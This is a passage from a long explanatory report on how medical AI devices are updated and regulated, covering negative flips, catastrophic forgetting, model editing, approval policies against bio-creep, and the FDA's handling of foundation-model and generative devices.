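where *c* is 1 if the old version got the image right and 0 if it did not. With α = 1 and β = 5, departing from a correct answer costs six times as much as departing from a wrong one. For two versions of the same small network, the negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks in each version lowered the flip rate to 1.70%, but a clinic would then have to run 16 networks on every image.

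Negative flips are more common when an update adds new labels, as when a skin classifier learns to recognise another disease. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* that extra labels shrink the margin, which is the gap between the right label's score and the highest score among the other labels, so a small change in the scores can change the answer. Their training method, which protects the margins of the old labels, reduced negative flips from 9.15% to about 6% on ImageNet and from 14.04% to 9.26% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels.

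A manufacturer can also keep the old version running alongside the new one and, for each image, choose between their answers or combine them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes this approach, along with training methods that cap the negative flip rate. Capping the rate doesn't ensure that the new version corrects any errors, since a copy of the old version would have no negative flips.

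These experiments used everyday photographs and many labels, so the rates could be quite different for a medical classifier with two labels. But even rare negative flips matter in medicine, particularly if they occur mostly in one group of patients.

Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, found a severe case in a model that used patient records instead of images. They simulated updates on 78,475 emergency department visits. The old model predicted hospital admission from vital signs and similar data, and the update added laboratory results, which only some patients had. The 20% of visits that the updated model scored highest included more of the patients who needed admission overall. But they included only 4.2% of such patients without laboratory results, compared with 18.8% for a model retrained on the old kinds of data. The result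 was similar at a second hospital.

The update added no information about the untested patients, but they moved down the list because other patients now scored higher. Siddappa and colleagues recovered most or all of the loss by setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results. They could do this only because they had looked at the two groups separately.

### Catastrophic forgetting

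The damage can be much greater if a developer retrains a network only on new cases. The network may lose most of what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, because nothing in the training preserves its old answers.

*MedPEFT-CL* (2025) reports large losses in a network that learned to outline structures in several kinds of medical image, one kind after another. Its score fell from 62.57% to 25.25% on a set of chest X-rays, and from 91.39% to 58.34% on Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images. Learning each new kind of image was a new task, and so a larger change than correcting for one make of scanner. But Theofilou, Thota and colleagues (2025), in *Stable-Drift*, also found forgetting when a classifier for COVID-19 was trained on CT scans from one hospital after another.

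There are several ways to limit forgetting. The simplest is rehearsal, in which the developer mixes old images into the new training data. Theofilou and colleagues chose the old images whose representation inside the network had moved most, and this worked better than choosing them at random. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty of the form

λ × Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ,old)²,

where *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old answers depend on weight *i*. The network can then change unimportant weights freely but finds it costly to change important ones. A third approach gives the network new weights for each new task.

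None of these methods removes the conflict between learning and remembering. *Prompt-Aware Adaptive Elastic Weight Consolidation for Continual Learning in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports up to 17.58% less forgetting on five medical datasets, so much of the forgetting may remain. In *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt*, Saqib, Saleem and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline structures in gynaecological images. Changing a small part of the network preserved performance on the old task but taught the network little of the new one. Changing a larger part improved performance on the new task but sharply increased forgetting, although using different learning rates in different parts helped. Rehearsal also requires the manufacturer to keep old images, and *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) notes that this creates privacy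 and storage problems.

### Correcting selected errors

Model editing aims to correct particular errors without retraining the whole network. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) judge an edit by whether it corrects the model's answer for the chosen image (reliability), corrects its answers for similar images (generalisation) and leaves unrelated answers unchanged (locality). *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) applies nearly the same criteria to medical models that answer questions about images.

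In *X-Edit*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to what Deng proposes. They trained classifiers on medical images, collected their mistakes on images kept out of training, corrected them with several methods, and measured accuracy on a separate test set. Two of the tasks involved grading liver fibrosis, or scarring. The table shows the change in test accuracy in percentage points. Each method corrected all the errors unless the table gives a smaller number.

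| Dataset | Errors | Training on the errors only | Retraining on all the data | X-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| RetinaMNIST | 38 | −3.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| DermaMNIST | 93 | −4.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 (92 corrected) |
| Liver fibrosis, stages 1–3 or 4 | 11 | −29.8 | −11.4 (10 corrected) | −5.7 |
| Liver fibrosis, stage 1 or 2–4 | 8 | −56.7 | −1.4 (4 corrected) | −4.3 |

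Training only on the errors made the liver classifiers much less accurate. In the last row, it corrected eight cases, but the classifier misclassified 80 more of the 141 test cases than before. Elastic weight consolidation did about as badly on both liver tasks. Yang and colleagues' editing method corrected 77 of the 93 DermaMNIST errors but lowered test accuracy by 28.4 points.

Liu and colleagues' own method, X-Edit, works like the second repair in the small example. It finds the layers that most influence the wrong answer and changes their weights only in directions that leave the network's internal signals almost unchanged for 500 "anchor" images, which are training images the classifier already gets right. A network has many more such directions than a classifier with two weights, so the damage elsewhere is usually smaller. But the mathematical guarantee covers only the anchors, and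 test accuracy still fell on four of the five tasks in the table. They also found that stronger edits corrected more errors but reduced accuracy more, and that using more anchors made this loss smaller.

Retraining on all the data did well on the three MedMNIST datasets, which is encouraging for Deng. A manufacturer that still has its training images may gain little from editing except speed. However, the liver tasks give reason for caution with small datasets, although those results are imprecise because there were only 141 test cases. Liu and colleagues reported only the overall change in accuracy. The 1.5-point gain on RetinaMNIST means six more correct answers out of 400, which could come from six positive flips and no negative ones, or from 26 positive flips and 20 negative ones.

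A manufacturer can instead leave the classifier's weights alone and add a program that corrects its answers. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) applies this method to classifiers of skin lesions and prostate tissue. One model uses the classifier's probabilities to predict whether the classifier is wrong. If so, a second model predicts whether the error is dangerous, such as calling a malignant lesion benign. When it predicts an error like that, the program switches to the most probable malignant diagnosis.

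Adding two models to check the classifier's answers reduced dangerous errors by 34.1% for skin lesions and 12.57% for prostate tissue. But when the first added model flagged an answer as wrong, it was right only 66% of the time for skin lesions and 49% for prostate tissue. The second model prevents some needless switches, but any correct answer that is still switched becomes a new error, called a negative flip. Leaving the classifier's weights unchanged makes a correction easier to undo, but a manufacturer still has to count the negative flips.

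### What updates do to users

A doctor who works with a classifier learns when to trust it. If an update moves its mistakes to different cases, that experience can mislead the doctor.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with crowd workers who judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. The workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing if they had the answer computed for them. Always accepting the advice would have earned nothing on average, so to make money they had to learn which kinds of object the system got wrong.

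Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the system's accuracy to 85% for some groups of workers. When the update only removed mistakes, the workers earned more. When it also introduced mistakes on new kinds of object, they had to relearn when to trust the system, and they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version.

The same researchers defined a compatibility score as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the table of 1,000 patients above, it is 880/900, or 97.8%. For one model that predicted deaths in hospital, retraining on 5,000 examples instead of 200 improved the predictions overall, but the score was only 40%. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötleş, Denton and Wiens, 2023) adapted the idea to models that rank patients by risk. Its training method raised compatibility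 by 0.019 without making the rankings less accurate overall.

The experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a hospital, because crowd workers are not clinicians and a radiologist can examine the scan as well as the software's answer. But clinicians also face a problem that the game left out. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who sees two patients with the same relevant symptoms and history, one before a software update and one after, and gets a different diagnosis from the software for each. The newer diagnosis may not be better, and the doctor may have no way to find out why the software's answer changed. Hatherley calls this "update opacity".

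Hatherley considers explanations that compare the old and new versions, reports on each update, and training for compatibility, and finds limits or risks in all of them. Knowing that the new version misses more small bleeds near the skull would help the doctor more than knowing that overall sensitivity rose by two points. When software gives results without a doctor's interpretation, an update cannot mislead the doctor in this way, but nobody catches the new mistakes.

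### Bio-creep

A manufacturer may update a classifier many times, and small losses can add up. Statisticians call a similar problem in drug trials "bio-creep". If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this risk after the FDA first suggested approving planned updates in advance. In their model, a manufacturer proposes a new version at regular intervals. The version may be better or worse, and the manufacturer may not know which. An approval policy then tests it on newly collected patient data. A new version is acceptable compared with an older one if

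- its sensitivity and specificity are each no more than a margin ε below the older version's, and
- at least one of them is higher.

The margin allows useful trade-offs, such as a large gain in sensitivity for a small loss of specificity. Feng and colleagues set it at five percentage points and simulated six policies. The table shows the sensitivity of the approved versions in three of their simulations.

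| Policy | What a new version must show | Proposals slowly get worse (final) | Proposals improve, then fall and rise (final) | Each proposal learns from more data (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | Nothing | Falls to guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Baseline | Acceptable compared with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Reset | Acceptable compared with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
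| BAC | Acceptable compared with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | The same, with easier testing after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Each update looked acceptable compared with the previous version, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower. Reset approved about nine such updates, and sensitivity and specificity each fell by about seven points.

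Baseline prevented most of that decline because it always compared new versions with the original. It did badly in the second simulation, where the original was poor. Once the software had improved, Baseline let the manufacturer replace a good version with a much worse one that still beat the original.

BAC, short for "bad approval count", prevented both kinds of decline. Because repeated testing will eventually let a bad version pass by luck, the policy limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time points to 0.2. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. If the policy divided the allowance equally among 15 tests, each would have about a 1.3% chance of approving a bad version, instead of the usual 5%. BABR increases the manufacturer's allowance when a new version proves better than the previous benchmark.

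As the last column shows, when the proposals were improving, the more cautious BAC and BABR ended with nearly the same sensitivity as Blind but took longer to reach it. Their average sensitivity over the whole period was almost ten points lower, which in practice would mean more missed patients. This supports the reformers' complaint about delay, but a regulator cannot know in advance that a manufacturer's updates will be good.

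The FDA advises comparing each update with both the original and the latest version, which combines Baseline and Reset. This should stop the software from becoming much worse than the original. But if sensitivity has risen from 80% to 90%, several small losses could still remove most of the gain. Also comparing each update with the best earlier version would help prevent this.

Even BAC can perform worse than never updating. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing, its average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the earlier guarantees require the patient data to follow the same distribution throughout, and looks for policies that still work when the distribution changes. This matters because changes in patients and scanners are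 among the main reasons to update a classifier. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Would retraining to zero errors avoid the problem?

Deng's procedure prevents one kind of negative flip. If the manufacturer keeps every old image, adds each new mistake and retrains until the classifier gets the whole set right, no stored case can go from right to wrong. This is an advantage over training on the new mistakes alone, but it depends on consistent labels and permission to keep the images.

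The guarantee does not extend to new patients, and two versions with perfect training scores can still classify those patients' images differently. Tunnelling might cause fewer negative flips than ordinary retraining because it starts from the old weights and introduces difficult images gradually, but Deng's 2026 paper reports no experiment that measures this.

Bio-creep would also be impossible to detect from the training scores, because every version would score 100% whether its sensitivity on new patients was rising or falling. Following Deng's advice to stop setting images aside for testing would remove the usual way to measure that sensitivity.

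One reason to expect drift from repeated corrections is that clinics discover false alarms more easily than missed disease. Suppose a retinal classifier misses 13 diseased patients and raises 94 false alarms among 1,000 people. If the clinic discovers 90 of the false alarms but only three of the misses, the manufacturer will add 90 healthy patients and three diseased ones to the training set. Retraining on them could make the classifier less likely to classify an image as diseased. It might then miss more diseased patients with each update, even though every reported mistake had been corrected. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by also checking a random sample of negative results.

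A regulator would therefore need to know whether the correction works on similar cases and whether it caused new errors. The manufacturer should test the new version on the stored photograph of the reported error and on new photographs of similar cases. It should also run the old and new versions on the same unseen images and count how many results changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, separately for diseased and healthy patients and for important subgroups. If the old version detected 300 diseased patients and the new one misses none of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of such patients it would miss is about 1%.

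Requiring zero negative flips would block many good updates. An update that detects 50 more cancers but misses two that the old version caught is probably worth releasing, unless the two misses reveal a dangerous pattern. But those misses are then known errors, and under Deng's rule the manufacturer would have to train on them before release. That would produce another version, which the manufacturer would need to test on fresh images to find out what else had changed.

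## How well do existing rules fit foundation models and generative models?

Deng calls the FDA's standards outdated because of a training method that nobody seems to have tested independently. Two bigger changes are a better test of whether the rules lag behind the technology. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that they can adapt to many tasks. Some companies are building devices on generative models, which write text or create images instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. The FDA has used its ordinary tests to clear classifiers adapted from foundation models. Generative devices are harder to evaluate this way because those tests are designed for a limited range of possible answers.

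### What changes in training

In ordinary supervised training, every image has a label for a particular task. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* gives the example of a classifier for pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung), which could not detect a rib fracture unless its developer retrained it from scratch.

A foundation model usually starts with self-supervised pretraining, which needs few labels or none. One common method hides patches of a scan and trains the network to fill them in. The loss is the difference between the network's output and the hidden pixels, so no doctor has to label the scan. After many scans, the network has learned shapes and textures that are useful for a wide range of tasks. The developer then adds a small output layer for a condition such as rib fractures and trains it on labelled scans. This step, called fine-tuning, needs far fewer labelled scans than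 starting from random weights, and the developer can reuse the pretrained model for the next condition.

Other methods change where the images come from. A developer with few examples of a rare disease can add synthetic images made by a generative model. In federated learning, hospitals keep their images, train separate copies of a network and send the company only the weights. The company usually averages the weights in proportion to each hospital's number of images. If a weight is 0.2 at a hospital with 3,000 images and 0.6 at one with 1,000, the shared value is (3,000 × 0.2 + 1,000 × 0.6) / 4,000 = 0.3. The hospitals then continue training from the averaged weights.

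### Which rules come under strain

In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe their training data and how well it represents the intended patients. A company that licenses a foundation model may not know which hospitals or countries the pretraining images came from. With federated learning, the company knows which hospitals took part but has to trust them to check their own labels. Synthetic images make the size of a dataset misleading. If a developer generates 1,000 pictures of a rare melanoma from 20 real ones, the 1,000 may contain little more information about the disease than the 20.

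Foundation models also make it harder to keep test data independent. A very large pretraining set may include images that the device's manufacturer later uses for testing. Suppose 80 of the 400 images in a test set were also in the pretraining set, and the classifier is right on 95% of those 80 but only 80% of the rest. Its measured accuracy would be 83%, three points too high. The effect is probably smaller if the pretraining data included the images without labels, and larger if it also included the radiologists' reports. The simplest protection is to test on scans taken after pretraining ended.

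Every device needs an intended use, but a foundation model has none of its own. This causes little trouble for a fine-tuned classifier, which can only give the answers its manufacturer built in. A generative model is harder to confine to its intended use. For example, a program meant to draft X-ray reports might also answer if a radiologist asked it which drug to prescribe.

Finally, a supplier may change a model that a device depends on. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the underlying model can affect which requests a device refuses and how it formats its output. A predetermined change control plan covers changes that the device's manufacturer expects, but the manufacturer may not hear of a supplier's update until afterward. The manufacturer can avoid this by running its own fixed copy of the model. Otherwise, it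 could check for updates by running the same test images every night. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, one changed answer would reveal an update. A generative model may word its answer differently each time, so the manufacturer would have to decide which differences matter.

### The first devices built on foundation models

In February 2025, the Israeli company Aidoc announced what it called the first FDA clearance of its kind for a device built on a foundation model. The software flags CT scans that show at least three acute rib fractures, so that radiologists can read them sooner. Based on the product and dates, this was probably the clearance the FDA granted on 11 December 2024.

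If so, the FDA treated the new foundation as a fairly routine change. It lists the application as a "special" 510(k), a quicker form for certain changes to a company's own device, and decided it in 26 days (FDA, 2024). Aidoc's summary in the same file describes the old and new versions as "identical in most aspects". The main differences were in the training process and the performance.

Aidoc tested the new version on 308 scans from five US sites, with three senior radiologists setting the reference standard. None of the test scans came from both the same centre and the same period as the training scans. The new version missed five of 104 positive scans (95.2% sensitivity) and raised false alarms on ten of 204 negative scans (95.1% specificity). The AUC was 97.2%, and its whole confidence interval was above the 95% goal. Aidoc could have submitted the same kind of evidence for a classifier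 trained entirely on labelled images.

In January 2026, Aidoc announced an FDA clearance for abdominal CT triage that added 11 conditions to the three already covered, according to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*. The company reported a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98% across the 11 new conditions.

A model with 98% specificity for each of 11 conditions can give false alarms to more than 2% of healthy patients. If the errors were independent, the chance of a healthy patient having no false alarms would be 0.98¹¹, or about 80%, so about one in five would have at least one. The share with a false alarm could be lower, because a single confusing scan may cause several at once. As foundation models make it easier to add conditions, regulators and hospitals will need error rates per patient as well as per condition.

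In March 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared another Aidoc product, which looks for four conditions, including pneumothorax and large aortic aneurysms. The summary describes a locked algorithm fine-tuned from a foundation model. The predicate was an Aidoc device for a single condition, also fine-tuned from a foundation model. Aidoc used 772 different scans from six sites and tested each condition on 280 of them. The FDA accepted that going from one condition to four did not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

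The public learns less about the training than about the tests. The 2024 and 2026 summaries contain the same paragraph on how Aidoc trained its algorithm, and it mentions only labelled images. FDA reviewers may have seen a fuller account in the confidential application. In July 2025 the FDA said it would look for ways to mark which devices on its public list use foundation models.

### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

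In September 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device enabled by generative AI. But in December 2025 the agency had cleared UpDoc, an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Its maker calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*.

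Patients talk to the app by voice or text. A language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from a plan set by the patient's doctor. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* refers to a "conversation service" but never mentions a language model. It lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and relies on software documentation and tests of whether patients and doctors could use the app safely. UpDoc's change control plan requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

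This design removes the risk that a language model will invent a dose, but the conversation still carries other risks. For example, if the software recorded a spoken glucose reading of 280 as 180, the algorithm would calculate the dose from the wrong number.

The two accounts may rest on different definitions. For a November 2024 meeting of its advisory committee, the FDA defined a generative device as one in which a generative model is integral to the output or function. Officials may consider UpDoc's language model secondary because it does not set the dose. A broader definition that covered any device using AI to generate data would make the official answer wrong even without UpDoc. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found more than 100 such devices, though none that used a language model.

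Devices that generate medical reports are closer to classifiers, and some have received a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA. The designation gives a company more contact with the agency and priority in review, but does not allow it to sell the product. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reported one in March for software from Cognita that assesses chest X-rays and drafts reports. Aidoc received another for a similar product, First Read, according to *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

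### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. On its page for the paper, the agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency also leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

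*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency recognises that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for a company to test a representative sample. A trial of IDx-DR could compare each result with one reference diagnosis, but two good radiologists may describe the same X-ray in different words, mention different minor findings and both be right.

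**Risk.** The FDA would place each function on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting under supervision and acting alone. The other is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples:

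| Function | Place on the grid |
|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Low risk |
| Advising whether to go to hospital with chest pain | High risk, though the software only gives information |
| Prescribing antibiotics alone for confirmed strep throat | Lower risk than the next example |
| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke alone | Very high risk |

A manufacturer could not lower its product's risk rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. The FDA would consider whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information may end with advice to act. Sending every patient to the emergency department would also count as a fault.

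The FDA suggests assessing a device's competency somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, who cannot be tested on every case they will meet. The first stage would be benchmarking, which means running many standard tests outside patient care. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, including clinical knowledge, recognition of emergencies, consistency across repeated runs, performance across patient groups, and staying within the intended use. The manufacturer would test the finished device rather than the foundation model alone.

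The second stage would be clinical confirmation, by one or more of five methods:

- running the device on past patients' data;
- "shadow deployment", in which it runs in a clinic but nobody sees its output;
- sessions with actors who play patients;
- expert review of its answers in real cases;
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Riskier devices would need stronger evidence, and some would not need a prospective study.

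A hypothetical program drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to correct and sign. In benchmarking, the company might submit the same X-ray 20 times to see whether a reported fracture appears in only some drafts. In a shadow deployment, experts could then compare the program's hidden drafts with the reports that radiologists had signed. They would count missed and invented findings and grade how dangerous each was.

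What counts as an error depends on the comparison. The FDA suggests comparing a program with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". If the median radiologist misses 10% of small lung nodules that a panel would find, a program that also misses 10% would match the median radiologist but make many errors by the panel's standard. The agency would also allow a language model to judge the answers, if it was as independent as a human expert. Separate ownership may not be enough, because two models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

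**Monitoring.** The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for declining performance. The agency also asks who should do this work and how companies should detect changes to a supplier's model (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

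Checking small samples would provide little protection. Suppose clinicians check 200 outputs a month, and the rate of serious errors doubles from 1% to 2%. They would find four errors a month on average instead of two, but in almost a quarter of months they would still find two or fewer.

A foundation model's developer could give the FDA a master file containing confidential information about the model's training data, known failures and planned updates. Device manufacturers could refer to this file in their applications without seeing the confidential information. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared this to a drug application that refers to confidential information about another company's gel capsule. Filing would be voluntary, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each manufacturer would still have to prove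 that its device was safe and effective.

Master files would directly address two of the problems, because reviewers could check the pretraining data for test images and learn how the supplier handles updates. But a supplier that earns little from medical devices has little reason to submit one. The FDA acknowledges this weak incentive and asks what would make the files useful.

### What the comments asked for

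The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute, which began before the paper, is over whether generative devices need a new framework. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the device industry group AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

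The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because without them two companies could place similar products differently. The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers and suppliers of foundation models, does not want the grid to become a new system of device classes. It also warns against sharp boundaries, which could lead companies to design products around the boundary instead of the risk.

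The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, humanlike ability. It would rather test the specific tasks that a device performs. The concern is reasonable, because a doctor who passes an exam on pneumonia can usually also recognise a slightly unusual case, but a model that answers the same questions correctly may fail when someone rewords them. The FDA's proposed tests of consistency and rewording would catch some of these failures, so the two sides may be closer than this dispute suggests.

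Groups representing doctors and hospitals were more concerned about responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want developers to answer for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Hospitals have an interest in this position, but a hospital that cannot see a supplier's updates is also poorly placed to test them.

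Views on monitoring are partly split in the same way. Innolitics, which advises device companies, strongly favours moving evidence collection from before a device's sale to after it. It argues that a trial examines one version in one population, often months before launch, while monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted. It also points out that companies would spend less before earning any revenue. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also welcomed more monitoring but told MedTech Dive that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

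Monitoring finds errors only after they have reached patients, so this exchange is easier to defend for software whose drafts a radiologist always checks than for software that acts alone. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that FDA guidance already allows some use of later data to settle doubts about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to rely on it.

British regulators are working on the same problem. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British officials discussed their efforts at a conference in Boston in October 2026. Both agencies are looking for frameworks "better suited" to generative products, so they accept that existing rules fit these products imperfectly.

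### How long the FDA takes to write guidance

The dates of the FDA's main documents are one measure of the lag. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) covers much of the history.

| Subject | First public step | Later steps | Final guidance | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned updates to AI devices | Discussion paper, April 2019 | Action plan, 2021; law, December 2022 | December 2024 | 5 years 8 months |
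| Evidence for AI devices in general | The same paper, April 2019 | Action plan, 2021; draft guidance, January 2025 | None by early December 2026 | 7 years 8 months so far |
| Generative devices | Committee meeting, November 2024 | Second meeting, November 2025; discussion paper, August 2026 | None by early December 2026 | 2 years so far |

If the FDA took as long to get from discussion paper to guidance for generative devices as it did for planned updates, the guidance would arrive in April 2032. This comparison is rough, since the FDA can now build on its earlier work, but even half that time would be long for a technology that changes every few months.

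Slow guidance does not always delay authorisation. The FDA authorised the first change control plans in 2020, four years before it finished its guidance on them. It also cleared Aidoc's products without any guidance devoted to foundation models. Until guidance is available, manufacturers learn from the agency's decisions what it will accept, which is easier for companies with experienced lawyers.

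Companies disagree about how much the wait for guidance on generative AI matters. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises them, told MedTech Dive that many are building administrative tools that need no FDA review, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, called guidance helpful but not critical. Its absence may be holding back some generative devices, though companies may also lack good enough products or the evidence to support them.

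### Do performance rules need rewriting for each new method?

Defenders of the current approach argue that a rule about results can outlast any particular training method. Aidoc's rib fracture software is evidence for this argument. The company changed how it built the classifier, tested the new version on unseen scans and received clearance in under a month.

A rule about training errors would adapt less well. In self-supervised pretraining, the network fills in hidden pixels, and there is no obvious point at which a guess becomes wrong. Deng's rule could apply to the labelled scans used for fine-tuning, but these may be a tiny share of the model's training data. For a program that writes reports, even errors in fine-tuning would be hard to count, because a report can differ from the radiologist's and still be correct.

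To judge a model's performance, regulators need to know something about how it was trained. A test score is misleading if the test images were in the pretraining data, and it soon goes out of date if a supplier can replace the model at any time. Regulators therefore need better information about foundation models, even if they set no rules on how developers train them. The case for making master files compulsory is strongest for devices that depend on a supplier's model, because the device manufacturers may not be able to answer the FDA's questions themselves.

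Generative devices also need new ways to measure performance. Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, the checks that a device meets its specification and serves its users' needs. On that view, the FDA can keep its legal test and develop better ways to apply it. Covington likewise sees no sign that the agency intends to set a separate standard of evidence for generative devices.

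Lenz also points out that the discussion paper does not explain how a manufacturer should define acceptable performance for a device whose output varies. New tests alone cannot solve this problem, because the manufacturer needs the definition before it can test the device. For a classifier, it can write "sensitivity of at least 85%", but for a program that drafts reports, it would have to decide which omissions matter, how often an invented finding is tolerable, and whether either error is acceptable if a radiologist can correct the draft.

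## Do the tests made before approval predict errors in clinical use?

A performance target protects patients only if a device that meets it in testing also meets it in ordinary hospitals. For most classifiers on the market, nobody has published the data needed to check this. When researchers have tested medical AI at new hospitals, it has usually done somewhat worse than in the original tests, and occasionally much worse.

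Critics of the FDA conclude that it should require more evidence before a company can sell a device. Some manufacturers conclude that premarket studies are a slow and costly way to predict performance, and that the agency should rely more on data from actual use.

### The case for more evidence before sale

Lunde argues that accuracy on stored images does not prove that a device helps anyone. A classifier might find more tumours, but patients benefit only if doctors act on the findings and the treatment works. A new drug needs clinical trials to show that it works, while most AI devices need only be substantially equivalent to a predicate. If the predicate never had a trial either, each new generation of devices has the same gap in evidence.

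Companies have little reason to collect more evidence voluntarily. Investors in start-ups care more about clearance than about proof of benefit, and insurers may pay for a cleared device without any data on patients' health. Lunde therefore proposes making evidence compulsory in three stages. Before clearance, a company would test its device on stored data from diverse patients and report results by demographic group. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in working clinics. Afterwards, it would run a trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centres, measuring outcomes such as deaths and readmissions.

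### The case for less review before sale

Patients also suffer when useful software arrives late, as Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. A chest X-ray taken at night in a rural American hospital may go unread for a long time. Radiologists in Sydney and London can use software that checks an X-ray for 100 or more findings in under 90 seconds, but Harrison.ai's American clearances cover only 13 conditions on chest X-rays and brain scans. The company cites a forecast that the United States could lack up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. If no radiologist can read a scan in time, software with an uncertain error rate could still be the safer choice.

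Under Harrison.ai's petition of October 2025, a company with one cleared software product for detecting, diagnosing or triaging findings in radiology could have launched others without a new 510(k). It would have had to monitor their performance and sell them only to facilities with suitable training programmes. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports that two other vendors, Lunit and Quibim, supported the idea. Quibim complained that companies now seek clearance for one finding at a time, although radiologists have to look for many at once. Similarly, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce says that badly calibrated rules for generative devices could delay access and discourage investment.

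Most comments on the petition opposed it. The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to existing ones. The American College of Radiology feared that hospitals would have to do more of the safety checks without extra payment. One vendor, RevealDx, asked the FDA to reject the petition because nobody had established how well monitoring after sale works for these products.

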